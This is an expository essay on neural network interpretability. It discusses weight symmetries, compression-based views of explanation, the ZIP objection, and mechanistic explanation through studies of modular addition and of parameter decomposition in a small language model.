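A list of weights also reflects choices that don't affect behaviour, such as the order of the neurons. In the ten-weight network, we can swap the two hidden units without changing what the network does, as long as we move their weights with them. The input weights (+1, −1) become (−1, +1), and the output weights [[+1, −1], [−1, +1]] become [[−1, +1], [+1, −1]]. The hidden weights happen to stay the same.

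Six of the ten numbers have now changed sign, but the network gives the same logits as before for every input. For the input (3, 5), the hidden state is now (0, 3) and then (0, 2) instead of (3, 0) and then (2, 0), but the logits are still (2, −2).

If we swap the two units in the altered network, the faulty −½ moves from the top left of the hidden weights to the bottom right. A warning that the top-left hidden weight causes errors would help only someone who had numbered the units in the same way. Sixteen hidden units can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, all of which give the same function.

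Scale is also arbitrary, as in the earlier version of the network with doubled input weights and halved output weights. We can also rescale a single neuron, because doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output. If we double the incoming weights of the original network's first hidden unit and halve its outgoing ones, the input weights become (+2, −1), the hidden weights [[−1, +2], [+½, −1]] and the output weights [[+½, −1], [−½, +1]]. (The top-left hidden weight connects the unit to itself, so we both double and halve it, which leaves it unchanged.) For (3, 5) the hidden state is now (6, 0) and then (4, 0), and the logits are still (2, −2). Any positive number works in place of 2, so infinitely many lists of weights describe this one function.

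This obstacle is less serious than the others, because we can remove much of the arbitrariness by convention. Before analysing the trained ten-weight network, ARC's researchers rescaled its hidden units so that both input weights had size 1. We could also list the neurons in a standard order. But two networks can compute the same function without being reordered or rescaled copies of each other. To check whether two networks compute the same function, we have to determine whether any input makes their outputs differ. This is another question about all inputs, and it can be as hard as the ones above.

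### Classes that people define by meaning

Even a being that had run all 10^5000 prompts and remembered every output could not yet say how the model responds to requests for medical advice, because it would first need to know which prompts are such requests.

Katz and colleagues did not face this problem. They proved, for example, that a certain network outputs the advice "strong right" if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. "Near" and "from the left" translate directly into ranges of distance and angle, which are among the network's inputs. Similarly, Hadad and colleagues could define a neighbourhood of an image by limiting how much each pixel may change.

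Nobody can define "requests for medical advice" as a range of token numbers. "Can I take two of these?" is a medical question if it is about tablets, but not if it is about free leaflets. "One side of Dad's face has gone droopy, should I let him sleep?" contains no medical terms but is an urgent medical question. A novelist who asks how a character would treat a wound might want the answer only for a book, or might be wounded. Whether a prompt belongs to the class depends on what the words mean and what someone is using them for. People will disagree about some cases, so two people could agree about every weight and every output and still disagree about whether a model refuses all requests for medical advice.

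Something in a good language model's weights probably distinguishes medical questions from other questions, but that part of the network does not come with a label. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that neurons and parameters often don't correspond neatly to meaningful roles. They also distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is a state inside the network, from its content, which is the thing in the world that the state stands for. Philosophers still disagree about what gives a state its content. It might depend on which inputs produce the state, for example, or on how the state affects the outputs. If it depends on the inputs, we can't determine the content from the weights alone, because we also need to know what the inputs are about.

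In practice, researchers begin with examples. Adolfi and colleagues found that one of the problems that can be solved quickly is finding neurons that respond strongly to every input in one set and weakly to every input in another. Someone could apply this to a thousand medical requests and a thousand other prompts. But a person has to sort the prompts first, and a neuron that separates these prompts might not separate new ones.

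People could train a second network to separate medical requests from other prompts. "The model refuses every prompt that this classifier labels as medical" would then be a precise statement about two lists of weights. Someone could in principle prove it, although all the difficulties of number and interaction would still apply. The proof would not cover medical requests that the classifier missed, and someone would have to decide which requests those were.

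## The view that explaining is compressing

For the ten-weight network, the formula "the logits are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁" covers every pair of numbers and is shorter than the weights and the rules for combining them. Some people think these two advantages go together. In their view, explaining something means finding a short description from which the rest follows.

### Theories as short programs

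In *On the intelligibility of the universe*, the mathematician Chaitin (2002) treats a scientific theory as a computer program that calculates the observations. The theory's complexity is then the program's length in bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

The idea that an explanation's length matters is much older than computers. Leibniz pointed out in 1686 that any finite set of points lies on the curve of some equation, but that the equation will be extremely complicated if the points are random. In 1932 the mathematician Hermann Weyl concluded that the notion of a law is empty if laws can be as complicated as we like, because then there is always a law.

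Chaitin (2005), in *Epistemology as Information Theory*, restated this point for programs, writing "Understanding is compression, comprehension is compression!" For any finite set of facts, there is a program as long as the facts that prints them. Since such a program always exists, having one doesn't explain anything, and a theory succeeds only to the extent that it is shorter than the facts.

Chaitin also proved that we usually can't tell whether a program is the shortest possible. To prove that no shorter program gives the same output as an N-bit program, we need a mathematical theory about N bits long. People who have failed to find a short description of a large network therefore can't normally prove that there isn't one.

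Philosophers of science developed a similar view, called unificationism, that counts assumptions or patterns of argument instead of bits. Friedman (1974) argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent assumptions we have to accept. Newton's laws, for example, cover planets, comets and falling apples, which had previously needed separate laws. Philip Kitcher held that scientists understand more when they can derive many conclusions by reusing a few patterns of argument.

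### Compressions that people can use

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld used the idea to define what it means for a person to understand something. He recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised a long proof about a system of logic to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten even one trivial step in the middle, they could not have recalled the rest. An experienced logician remembers only the strategy and the rules of the system, and can rebuild the proof from those.

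By Wilkenfeld's definition, one person understands a thing better than someone else does to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. What counts as useful depends on the context.

The description and the ability to unpack it must both belong to the person. Wilkenfeld says that someone who only knows which button starts a prediction program does not understand much. People with a network's weights and a computer to run them on are in roughly this position.

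The person must also be able to work with the description. Logicians can define "and", "or", "not" and the other logical connectives using a single symbol, the Sheffer stroke, where A ↑ B means "not both A and B". But "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer statements soon become unreadable. The philosopher Paul Humphreys used this example against unificationism, because the system is more unified than ordinary logic but harder to understand. Wilkenfeld replies that most people could only learn such a system by heart, so for them it isn't a compression.

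He admits that not every compression brings understanding. Someone might notice a run of similar symbols in a proof, remember a quick rule for that run, and memorise everything else. He answers that people hardly ever find such tricks useful, and that the compressions they do find useful mostly bring understanding. His definition therefore depends heavily on a claim about human memory. If people were much better at storing strings of symbols, the definition would count many more such tricks as understanding.

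### One network in three sizes

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to return the largest number in a short list. Suppose the list contains four integers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists, and each answer takes 6 bits to write down. We can describe what the network does in at least three ways:

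| Description | Size | Agrees with the network |
|---|---|---|
| A table of all the answers | 12.6 megabytes | always |
| The 8,320 weights, at 32 bits each | 33 kilobytes | always |
| "Return the largest" | a few dozen bytes | on about 99.9% of lists |

The weights take up less than 1/300 of the space of the table and, with a short program to run them, give exactly the same answers. They are therefore a very good compression of the network's behaviour and, by Chaitin's standard, a successful theory of the table. If shortness were enough for understanding, people who had the weights would already understand the network quite well.

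The rule is about a thousand times shorter than the weights, but it is wrong about the network on roughly one list in a thousand, where the network fails to return the largest number. The minimum description length principle is a standard way to compare an exact description with an inexact one. We add the length of the model, L(M), to the length of the extra information we need to recover the data from the model, L(D | M). The best model is the one with the smallest total.

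The weights need no corrections, so their total is 33 kilobytes. The rule's L(M) is tiny, but it has about 17,000 exceptions. Each exception takes 24 bits for the four numbers and 6 bits for the network's answer, so together they take about 63 kilobytes, nearly twice the size of the weights. A more efficient code could reduce this, but if the exceptions follow no pattern, even the best code needs about 36 kilobytes.

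So the rule is a better compression only if we don't mind losing the exceptions. Losing them is fine for someone who wants to know roughly what the network is for, but an engineer needs them to work out when the network fails.

In most sciences, we would have another reason to prefer the simple rule. Wilkenfeld gives the example of 22 noisy data points that roughly follow a quadratic curve. A much more complicated curve can fit these points better, but the quadratic will probably predict new ones better, because the complicated curve also fits the noise. This argument is weaker for the small transformer, because its outputs contain no measurement error, so the 17,000 wrong answers are as much a part of its behaviour as the right ones.

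### From understanding to interpretability

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies Wilkenfeld's idea to neural networks. It treats an explanation as an answer to a "why" question that compresses a series of observations, so that a person can reproduce them or predict new ones. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions.

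Training data come from a world that has regularities like this. If a network does well on inputs it has never seen, it must have captured some of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think a good explanation should show which ones and how. They call the idealised account of how the network does this its "ur-explanation", and they think researchers can extract it from the network instead of inventing a plausible story. They acknowledge that this relies on the conjecture that people can understand the general methods networks learn.

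Their standard requires a good explanation to be explanatorily faithful as well as short, meaning that its steps match the intermediate results the network computes at each layer. "Return the largest" includes no intermediate results, so it fails this test even on the lists where it gives the right answer.

They also say that only compressions that help people understand are explanations, since it isn't obvious that a ZIP file gives more understanding than the original file. This excludes ZIP files, but it assumes that we can already tell what helps people understand, which the compression view was supposed to explain.

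### The ZIP file

A ZIP program replaces repeated strings with references to where they first occurred, and gives common symbols shorter codes. Zipping a file of weights produces a smaller file from which anyone can recover every weight exactly. *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, an online post, credits Jake Mendel with asking why, if understanding is compression, this doesn't count as understanding the network.

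One reply to the post suggests that the file shrinks because trained weights look roughly like random draws from a bell curve, and the usual way of storing numbers is wasteful for such draws. The 32-bit format uses eight bits for a number's rough size, but most of the draws have similar sizes, so those eight bits hold only about two and a half bits of information. Even a perfect code would therefore save only about a sixth of the file, and it would save just as much on random numbers. A later comment proposes testing this by zipping a trained network and a set of random numbers of the same shape. If both shrink by the same amount, the compression isn't using any structure that training put in the weights.

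This makes ZIP files less impressive, but a short description still isn't necessarily an explanation. A better compression program might find real regularities in the weights and store them in a code that nobody can read. The program that trained the small transformer might be shorter than any ZIP file of its weights. If the training examples were random lists, a few kilobytes of code and the random seed could reproduce all 8,320 weights on the same hardware.

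Chaitin says he doesn't care how long a program takes to run, so by his measure this would be the best theory of the weights so far. But to learn from it what the network does with a particular list, we would have to train the network and then run it.

### What else a compression might need

The post itself suggests that understanding also requires access, meaning that we can answer one question about something without going through everything we know. A code is *locally decodable* if we can recover any one part of the original by reading only a small part of the encoded version. A ZIP file isn't, because its references point back to earlier data that we have to unpack first.

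According to the post, local decodability can require a much longer code. If we want to recover any bit of a message by reading only two bits of the code, the code's length must grow exponentially with the length of the message. But these codes must also work when part of the encoded message is damaged, and an explanation of a network doesn't obviously need to. If the file is undamaged, we can zip the weights in small separate blocks, which takes slightly more space than zipping them all together. We could then look up the 5,000th weight by unzipping a single block, but we would understand the network no better than before.

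The problem is that people don't have questions about individual weights. One commenter asks why the parts that matter should be parts of the original file, when many explanations have more abstract parts. Asking for quick access to outputs instead doesn't help much. The 12.6-megabyte table lets us look up the network's output for any single list immediately, but we would have to go through the whole table to learn whether the network ever returns a number that isn't in the list. Local decodability describes something people want from an explanation only if the questions are about classes of inputs.

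Another way to repair the view is to try to shorten the complete record of running the network on every input, instead of the weights. For the small transformer, this record contains on the order of a hundred billion multiplications. Zipping the weights doesn't shorten it, because we still have to unpack them and run every case. We can shorten the record with an argument that covers many inputs at once, like the algebra for the ten-weight network.

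Gross and colleagues found some support for this approach when they proved lower bounds on the accuracy of their transformers. Shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding of how a network works. The approach deals with the ZIP objection better than local decodability does, because it explains why a ZIP file doesn't help. It is also a stricter standard, because the rule "return the largest" doesn't shorten the record until someone has shown how closely the network follows it.

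A third approach, from another comment on the post, is to compress into units that mean something. The comment imagines a network that contains four weights arranged in a square:

[[0.588, −0.809], [0.809, 0.588]]

A ZIP program processes the weights as four numbers, two of them the same, but someone who knows some geometry can recognise them as a rotation by 54 degrees. (The comment gives the angle as 36 degrees, which is a mistake, since 0.588 is the cosine of 54 degrees.) The four weights take up 128 bits, while nine bits are enough to store any whole number of degrees from 0 to 359.

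The shorter version is also easier to think with. We can see immediately that this part of the network leaves the length of any arrow unchanged, and we can work out that applying it 20 times returns every arrow to where it started, because 20 × 54° = 1,080°, which is three full turns. This would be hard to see from the four decimals, and harder still from a ZIP file of them.

However, "rotation" is a useful unit only for people who know what rotations are. Another commenter points out that physicists' best theory of particles, written in Chinese, is a highly compressed account of the universe, but someone who can't read Chinese couldn't understand any of it. So whether a compression explains anything depends partly on what the reader already knows.

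### Making the conditions precise

Two papers from 2026 try to specify more precisely which short descriptions are good. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines an algorithm as a finite diagram of steps, each labelled with an operation on some kind of data. By this definition, a network's list of matrices is already an algorithm, but Seiller thinks it is too detailed to be informative, because an algorithm should be something people can understand and communicate.

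He therefore asks whether a program has a *succinct* algorithm, meaning one much smaller than the program. More exactly, for a program of size n, the algorithm's size must be at most f(n), where f(n)/n shrinks towards zero as n grows. An algorithm that stays at half or a tenth of the program's size as the program grows is not succinct.

Seiller shows that the share of programs with succinct algorithms approaches zero as programs get larger, because there are too few short descriptions. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^501 strings of 500 bits or fewer, so at most one 1,000-bit program in 2^499 has a description half its length or less.

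This argument needs a fixed procedure for turning each algorithm back into a program. Otherwise, the one-step algorithm "compute the answer" would fit every program and always be succinct. The result is also about programs in general, and trained networks are not a random sample of them. It shows that we can't assume a network has a succinct algorithm, but it leaves open whether training tends to produce networks that have one.

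Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, start from the minimum description length principle. They divide the total description length into the complexity of an explanation and the information needed to correct its mistakes. A user decides how much error is acceptable, and the best explanation is the simplest one within that limit. They use a limit instead of minimising the sum because the network's weights are known exactly. For the small transformer, setting the limit makes the choice between the weights and "return the largest" explicit.

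They also require an explanation to have parts that people can describe separately and then put back together. Each description must be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what the part does, to within the acceptable error. Calling a part "a mathematical function" is true but too vague to allow this.

The complexity of an explanation then depends on the length of the description of the parts and their connections, and on how hard the parts are for a person to understand. Rewriting a network in a shorter form improves the explanation only if it saves more in length than it adds in difficulty. Replacing the four decimals with "rotate by 54 degrees" improves the explanation because the phrase is both shorter and easier to understand. A ZIP file of the weights would not improve it, since it saves little length and nobody can say what any piece of it means.

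This is the clearest account of why length alone is not enough, but it doesn't measure the hardest quantity, which is how difficult each part is to understand. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that this difficulty depends on the person and that researchers have studied it much less than length. They suggest measuring length with a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of parts people are likely to understand, such as parts with few connections. If the code ranks parts correctly, a shorter description is always a better explanation. But whoever designs the code must already have judged what people understand, so the compression doesn't supply that judgement.

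### Kepler and the stenographer

Philosophers have more often described understanding as grasping how things are connected than as compressing them. *Compressing Graphs* combines the two ideas by treating what a person understands as a network of connections that they can compress. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) also link the two ideas in *Why We Care About Understanding*, but deny that understanding and compression are the same thing.

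They compare two ways of shortening the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets' positions. Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of observations to three laws. A stenographer could instead rewrite the whole catalogue in shorthand. Both compress the records, but only Kepler's laws help anyone understand the planets.

According to Queloz and Beckmann, understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts depend on each other, which lets us predict what it will do. We don't need to store separately what we can predict. Someone who knows Kepler's laws and a few facts about Venus's orbit can calculate the planet's positions without keeping a list of them. Compression is therefore a by-product of having a good model, or, in their phrase, its "representational shadow".

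Queloz and Beckmann point out that a ZIP program uses real patterns in a text, namely recurring strings and common symbols, without understanding the text. Other researchers have used an ordinary file compressor to generate new data, although the results were noisy. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that every compression reflects some structure, and that we should ask what the structure belongs to. In Kepler's laws it belongs to the motion of the planets, while in the shorthand it belongs to Brahe's writing.

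This is a good answer to the ZIP objection as Mendel posed it. If the boring explanation is right, zipping the weights exploits a regularity in how computers store numbers. It would work just as well on an untrained network, so we learn nothing from it about what the trained network does.

The answer works less well for the weights themselves, because people can use them to predict what the network will do with an input that nobody has tried. They can do the same with a ZIP file of the weights once it is unpacked. Brahe's catalogue, in shorthand or not, doesn't enable anyone to predict where Venus will be next year. So we can't use an inability to predict as grounds for saying that people who have the weights lack understanding. Queloz and Beckmann could reply that these people have a file and not a mental model, much as Wilkenfeld said of the person who knows which button to press.

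Queloz and Beckmann think neural networks can have a kind of understanding. They compare models by how simple they are and how well they predict. Brahe's catalogue does badly on both, and Kepler's and Newton's laws do well on both. Many neural networks predict very well, but their models are enormous and unreadable. Queloz and Beckmann call this "opaque understanding".

They think that people prefer a few simple principles partly for social reasons. Someone who understands a subject often has to teach it or show others that their understanding can be trusted, and a conversation has room for only a few principles. Training a network only to make accurate predictions doesn't create this pressure, so we shouldn't be surprised if the resulting network is too complicated to explain.

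The importance given to simplicity is then a matter of choice. Queloz and Beckmann represent it by a number λ and look for the model that minimises L(D | M) + λL(M). They suggest that a physicist might choose a high λ and an ethnographer a low one. With the most efficient code for patternless exceptions, the small transformer's weights give a slightly lower total than "return the largest" if λ is 1, but "return the largest" gives the lower total if λ is more than about 1.1.

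People can remember a sentence but not 8,320 numbers, so for them λ is surely much higher than that, and the rule is the better model. But the rule does not help them with the 17,000 lists the network gets wrong. To predict those errors without running the network on every list, they would need to know how it arrives at its answers.

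## The view that explaining is finding the mechanism

Someone who opens a pendulum clock can see a spring, a train of gears, and a pendulum that lets the gears advance one tooth at a time. If they understand how these parts work together, they can explain why the clock keeps time and predict that it will run slow if the pendulum's bob slips down. Many philosophers think explanations in biology and neuroscience work like this. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability mostly want this kind of explanation for neural networks.

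### Parts, activities and organisation

In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define a mechanism as a set of things and their activities, organised so that they regularly produce certain changes. In the ten-weight network, the main parts are the two hidden units, and the weights connect them so that the second step subtracts the first number from the second number. Millière and Buckner point out that an explanation of this kind shows people where they could intervene to change the behaviour, which a deduction from a general law need not do.

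In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The top level is what the system computes and why. The middle level is how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that turn the inputs into the outputs. The bottom level is the physical machinery that carries out those steps. A cash register, for example, adds up prices. It might do this by adding decimal digits from the right and carrying, and it might use toothed wheels or electronic circuits.

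The claim that the ten-weight network sorts its two numbers is right at the top level but wrong at the middle level, which is the main focus of mechanistic interpretability.

Researchers usually test a claim about a mechanism using the philosopher James Woodward's account of causes, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. On this account, a flagpole's shadow does not cause the pole's height, because lengthening the shadow, say by waiting until the Sun is lower, doesn't change the height.

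We can apply the test to the ten-weight network. If the second hidden unit holds the first number when it is negative, then setting that unit to zero after the first step should make the network treat every negative first number as 0. For (−4, −1), the hidden state after the first step is (0, 4). Changing it to (0, 0) changes the logits from (3, −3) to (−1, 1), and the network wrongly points to −1. For (3, 5), setting the unit to zero makes no difference. Someone who thought the network sorted its inputs would have no reason to predict this pattern.

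An intervention can also show that a part matters without showing what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song immediately, but finches with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing also upsets regions downstream, so it can't show what the silenced region contributes by itself. Similarly, when researchers remove an attention head from a language model, a component that moves information between positions in a text, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss. Hu and colleagues therefore want researchers to state what operation a part performs, and to predict which quantities should change when they disturb it and which should not. Even then, researchers would have to work out how the parts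 depend on each other.

### Studying networks like organisms

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex networks the way biologists study organisms. Biologists break a capacity down into simpler ones (decomposition), find which parts are responsible for each (localisation), and sometimes try to rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition).

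Kästner and Crook's main example is the work of Chris Olah and his colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. The researchers generated images that made particular neurons respond as strongly as possible, and used the images to group the neurons of the first five layers into families, such as line neurons and curve neurons. They then traced the connections back from the curve neurons to the input. Early neurons respond to small striped patterns, later ones combine these into lines, and the curve neurons combine lines and simpler curves. The circuit they traced has about 50,000 weights.

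The "curve" neurons still responded to artificial curves when the researchers changed the fill and colour, which is evidence against the rival explanation that they responded only to certain curved objects. One of the researchers then set the weights of a similar circuit by hand, following their own explanation of the original, and it responded to images in much the same way. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because a circuit based on a wrong one would probably have behaved differently. But people could have guessed how to build a curve out of lines before they looked inside the network, and they have no such guess for most of what a language model does.

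Kästner and Crook think that knowing a model's mechanisms would help people anticipate its failures in new situations. They cite CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label that reads "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written text, which makes the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

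### Why the weights are the place to look

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) gives the best general argument for this approach. Olah starts from the fact that nobody can survey what a network does with every possible input. Restricting the survey to realistic inputs doesn't help enough, because even a realistic photograph can change in a huge number of ways. For instance, any object might enter the picture from any side.

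Like neural networks, the programs that reverse engineers study accept far too many inputs to test. The engineers often manage to understand them anyway, because the code is a finite description of everything the program does. A network's weights are finite too. In Olah's analogy, they correspond to a compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations, which are the numbers that units pass on during a forward pass, to the computer's memory. On this view, explaining a network means using its weights as evidence to find the mechanism.

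The analogy also shows why someone can have all the weights and still be puzzled. The instruction *y = x + 5* means little to a person who doesn't know what *x* and *y* stand for, and a compiled program usually doesn't include the variable names. The engineer has to work out which parts of memory belong together and what each represents. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so researchers can't interpret it until they know what those activations mean. This is harder because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah thinks finding the right units, the network's equivalent of variables, is arguably the central task.

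The argument gives a good reason to look in the weights, but it doesn't guarantee that researchers will understand what they find. The networks that Katz and colleagues built from logic puzzles also have finitely many weights, yet it is hard to tell what they can output even when we know what every part is for. Compiled programs also differ from trained networks in that a person first wrote them, usually in a language designed for people to read. Olah himself expects the work to be at least as hard as taking apart a large, complicated program.

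### Adding numbers on a circle

The best-known success of this approach concerns a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the sum is 150, so the answer is 37. Each number runs from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

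Nanda and colleagues trained the network, which has about 227,000 weights, on 30% of the pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. The researchers wanted to know what the network had learned.

Researchers found that a neural network trained to add modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, turns addition into rotation. A clock face works similarly, since four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, where the numbers lie along a line and never wrap round. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly round a circle, each step is 360° ÷ 113, or about 3.19°. The number 100 is then at 318.6° and 50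 is at 159.3°. These angles add up to 477.9°, which is one full turn plus 117.9°, the position of 37.

The network represents a number *a* by the coordinates of its point on a circle, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k*, called the frequency, determines how many steps round the circle each number counts for. To combine two rotations, the network uses identities from school trigonometry:

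cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The middle of the network computes these two quantities approximately. The final weights then use a third identity to give a score to every possible answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

For any given *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are fixed numbers, so this score is a weighted sum of quantities the network already has. A cosine is never more than 1, and this one equals 1 only when *c* is the correct answer.

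With a single frequency, however, some wrong answer would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the correct answer's 1. The network therefore uses five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5, an answer off by one scores about −2, and the best wrong answers, which are off by 16, score about 2.6.

These scores depend only on how far *c* is from the correct answer. The gap between 5 and 2.6 is the same for 100 and 50 as for every other pair, so one short calculation covers all 12,769 pairs. A table of 12,769 answers would be just as accurate, but it would not show why the answers are right.

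That calculation is about an idealised algorithm, and the researchers still had to show that the network follows it. They found that the five cosine terms account for 95% of the variation in the logits. They also intervened:

- When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the loss rose sharply. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%.
- The final weights read the 512 middle units almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers kept only those directions, the loss halved. When they removed them, it rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.

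The researchers identified the five frequencies from patterns in the weights and activations before they ran these interventions, so the results could have proved them wrong. The results are good evidence of what the parts do as well as whether they matter, which is what Hu and colleagues ask for.

The explanation doesn't match the network perfectly. In two of these tests, the network did better after the researchers stripped it down to fit the explanation, so the explanation describes a slightly better network than the real one. Of the 512 middle units, 79 didn't closely fit the pattern of using a single frequency. These discrepancies hardly matter for modular addition, but explaining the network's remaining error would require studying the parts that the explanation leaves out.

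Researchers have since treated this network as solved and built on it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that transformers that multiply modulo a prime number turn multiplication into addition by using exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier analyses had found that such networks use all the frequencies at once, which suggested a messier algorithm. Ordering the numbers by exponent leaves only a few frequencies, and the familiar rotations appear. The weights had looked messy because researchers were using the wrong variables, much as Olah's analogy would suggest.

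Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits to solve much harder tasks. Networks trained in similar ways can also learn different algorithms, so an explanation of one network may not apply to another.

### Splitting a language model's weights into pieces

Nanda and colleagues could recognise trigonometry when they saw it, but nobody knows in advance what to look for in a language model, so researchers need a procedure that finds the parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) propose one called adversarial parameter decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices that add up to it. Each rank-one matrix computes a single weighted sum of the incoming numbers and outputs a fixed pattern scaled by that sum.

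The hidden weights of the ten-weight network, [[−1, +1], [+1, −1]], form just one such piece. It reads the first unit minus the second, which equals x₀, and writes −x₀ to the first unit and x₀ to the second. The altered network, which has −½ in the top left, needs two pieces. One is the same as before. The other, which is the fault, reads the first unit and writes half of it back to the same unit. Removing this second piece would not change the logits on (−1, −4) or (4, 1), so it isn't needed there. On (4, 3.5), removing it would correct the network's mistake.

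There are many other ways to split the same matrix, and most of them would be less helpful. Bushnaq and colleagues train the pieces to meet four conditions:

- They add up to the original weights.
- On any one input, the output depends on as few of them as possible.
- Removing the other pieces, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

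The third condition is the strictest. Two pieces can cancel out, like the two copies of x₁ in Hadad and colleagues' example, so a test that removed all the supposedly unneeded pieces together might wrongly suggest that neither matters. Without the third condition, the method could also satisfy the other conditions by creating a separate piece for every text in the training data, each of which reproduces the right output by itself. These pieces would form a giant lookup table unrelated to how the model works.

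There are too many combinations of removals to try them all, so a second network predicts which pieces are needed for each input, and a search program looks for the combination of removals among the other pieces that does the most damage. This search makes the method adversarial. Training then adjusts the pieces and the predictions to reduce the damage. The method assumes that a network uses only some of its mechanisms on any one input, since there would be no separable parts to find if every input used all of them.

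The researchers applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which only about 10,000 were used. On average, the model needs 205 of these, or about 2%, at each position in a text. Many have a recognisable role. For example, one responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Two pieces together make the model attend to the words it has just read. They do this across several attention heads, so someone who studied the heads one at a time could miss the pattern.

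The pieces don't capture everything the model does. When the researchers kept only the pieces that each input supposedly needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original model had after roughly a tenth of its training.

### Six pieces or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces of the model responsible. When they removed as many pieces as they could while keeping the prediction, six remained. These form two pathways. One carries the information that a princess is female forward to the next word, and the other detects the verb "lost" and favours a pronoun as the next word. With just these six pieces, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

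The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they are not the whole mechanism, because they can't suppress pathways that lead to other words. When the search program chose which of the remaining pieces to put back, and how strongly, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. To find an account that held up better, the researchers had to keep 150 pieces, and they did not try to understand all of them. Even then, the search could reduce the probability to 0.443.

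Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem probably affects much of the existing research on circuits, because researchers often identify a circuit by removing everything else and checking that the behaviour survives. The smaller account has some value, since the same six pieces also give "her" for "The lady lost". But it explains how the model *could* arrive at "her" and leaves out much of what the model actually does.

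For "The prince lost", the model predicts "his". The account of this prediction has 160 pieces, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess account. Here too the researchers found six pieces that are enough for the prediction. When they ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model may default to male pronouns unless something in the text counts against them, which is the kind of fact people hope to learn from a mechanism.

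### Editing by hand

If the researchers have correctly identified what a piece does, they should be able to predict the effect of changing it. They chose a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They left the combination it reads alone and changed what it writes, so that it would strongly favour the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

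They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to a weight matrix from examples. With 947 examples, LoRA produced the surprised faces with fewer side effects than the hand edit, in the surrounding text and in text generally. With only ten examples, LoRA still did better in the surrounding text but worse in text generally. They admit that they picked emoticons because only a few pieces seemed to deal with them.

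The edit therefore passes Woodward's test for one piece, since changing that piece had the effect the explanation predicted. The edit is less impressive as engineering, because people with enough examples could get a better result without understanding anything about the piece.

### What the pieces leave unexplained

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their method, including that a longer search finds more damaging ways to remove the pieces it counts as unneeded. They measure the damage by how far the model's predictions diverge from the original ones, where 0 means no difference. The divergence is 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps. Some of the removed pieces evidently matter in certain combinations.

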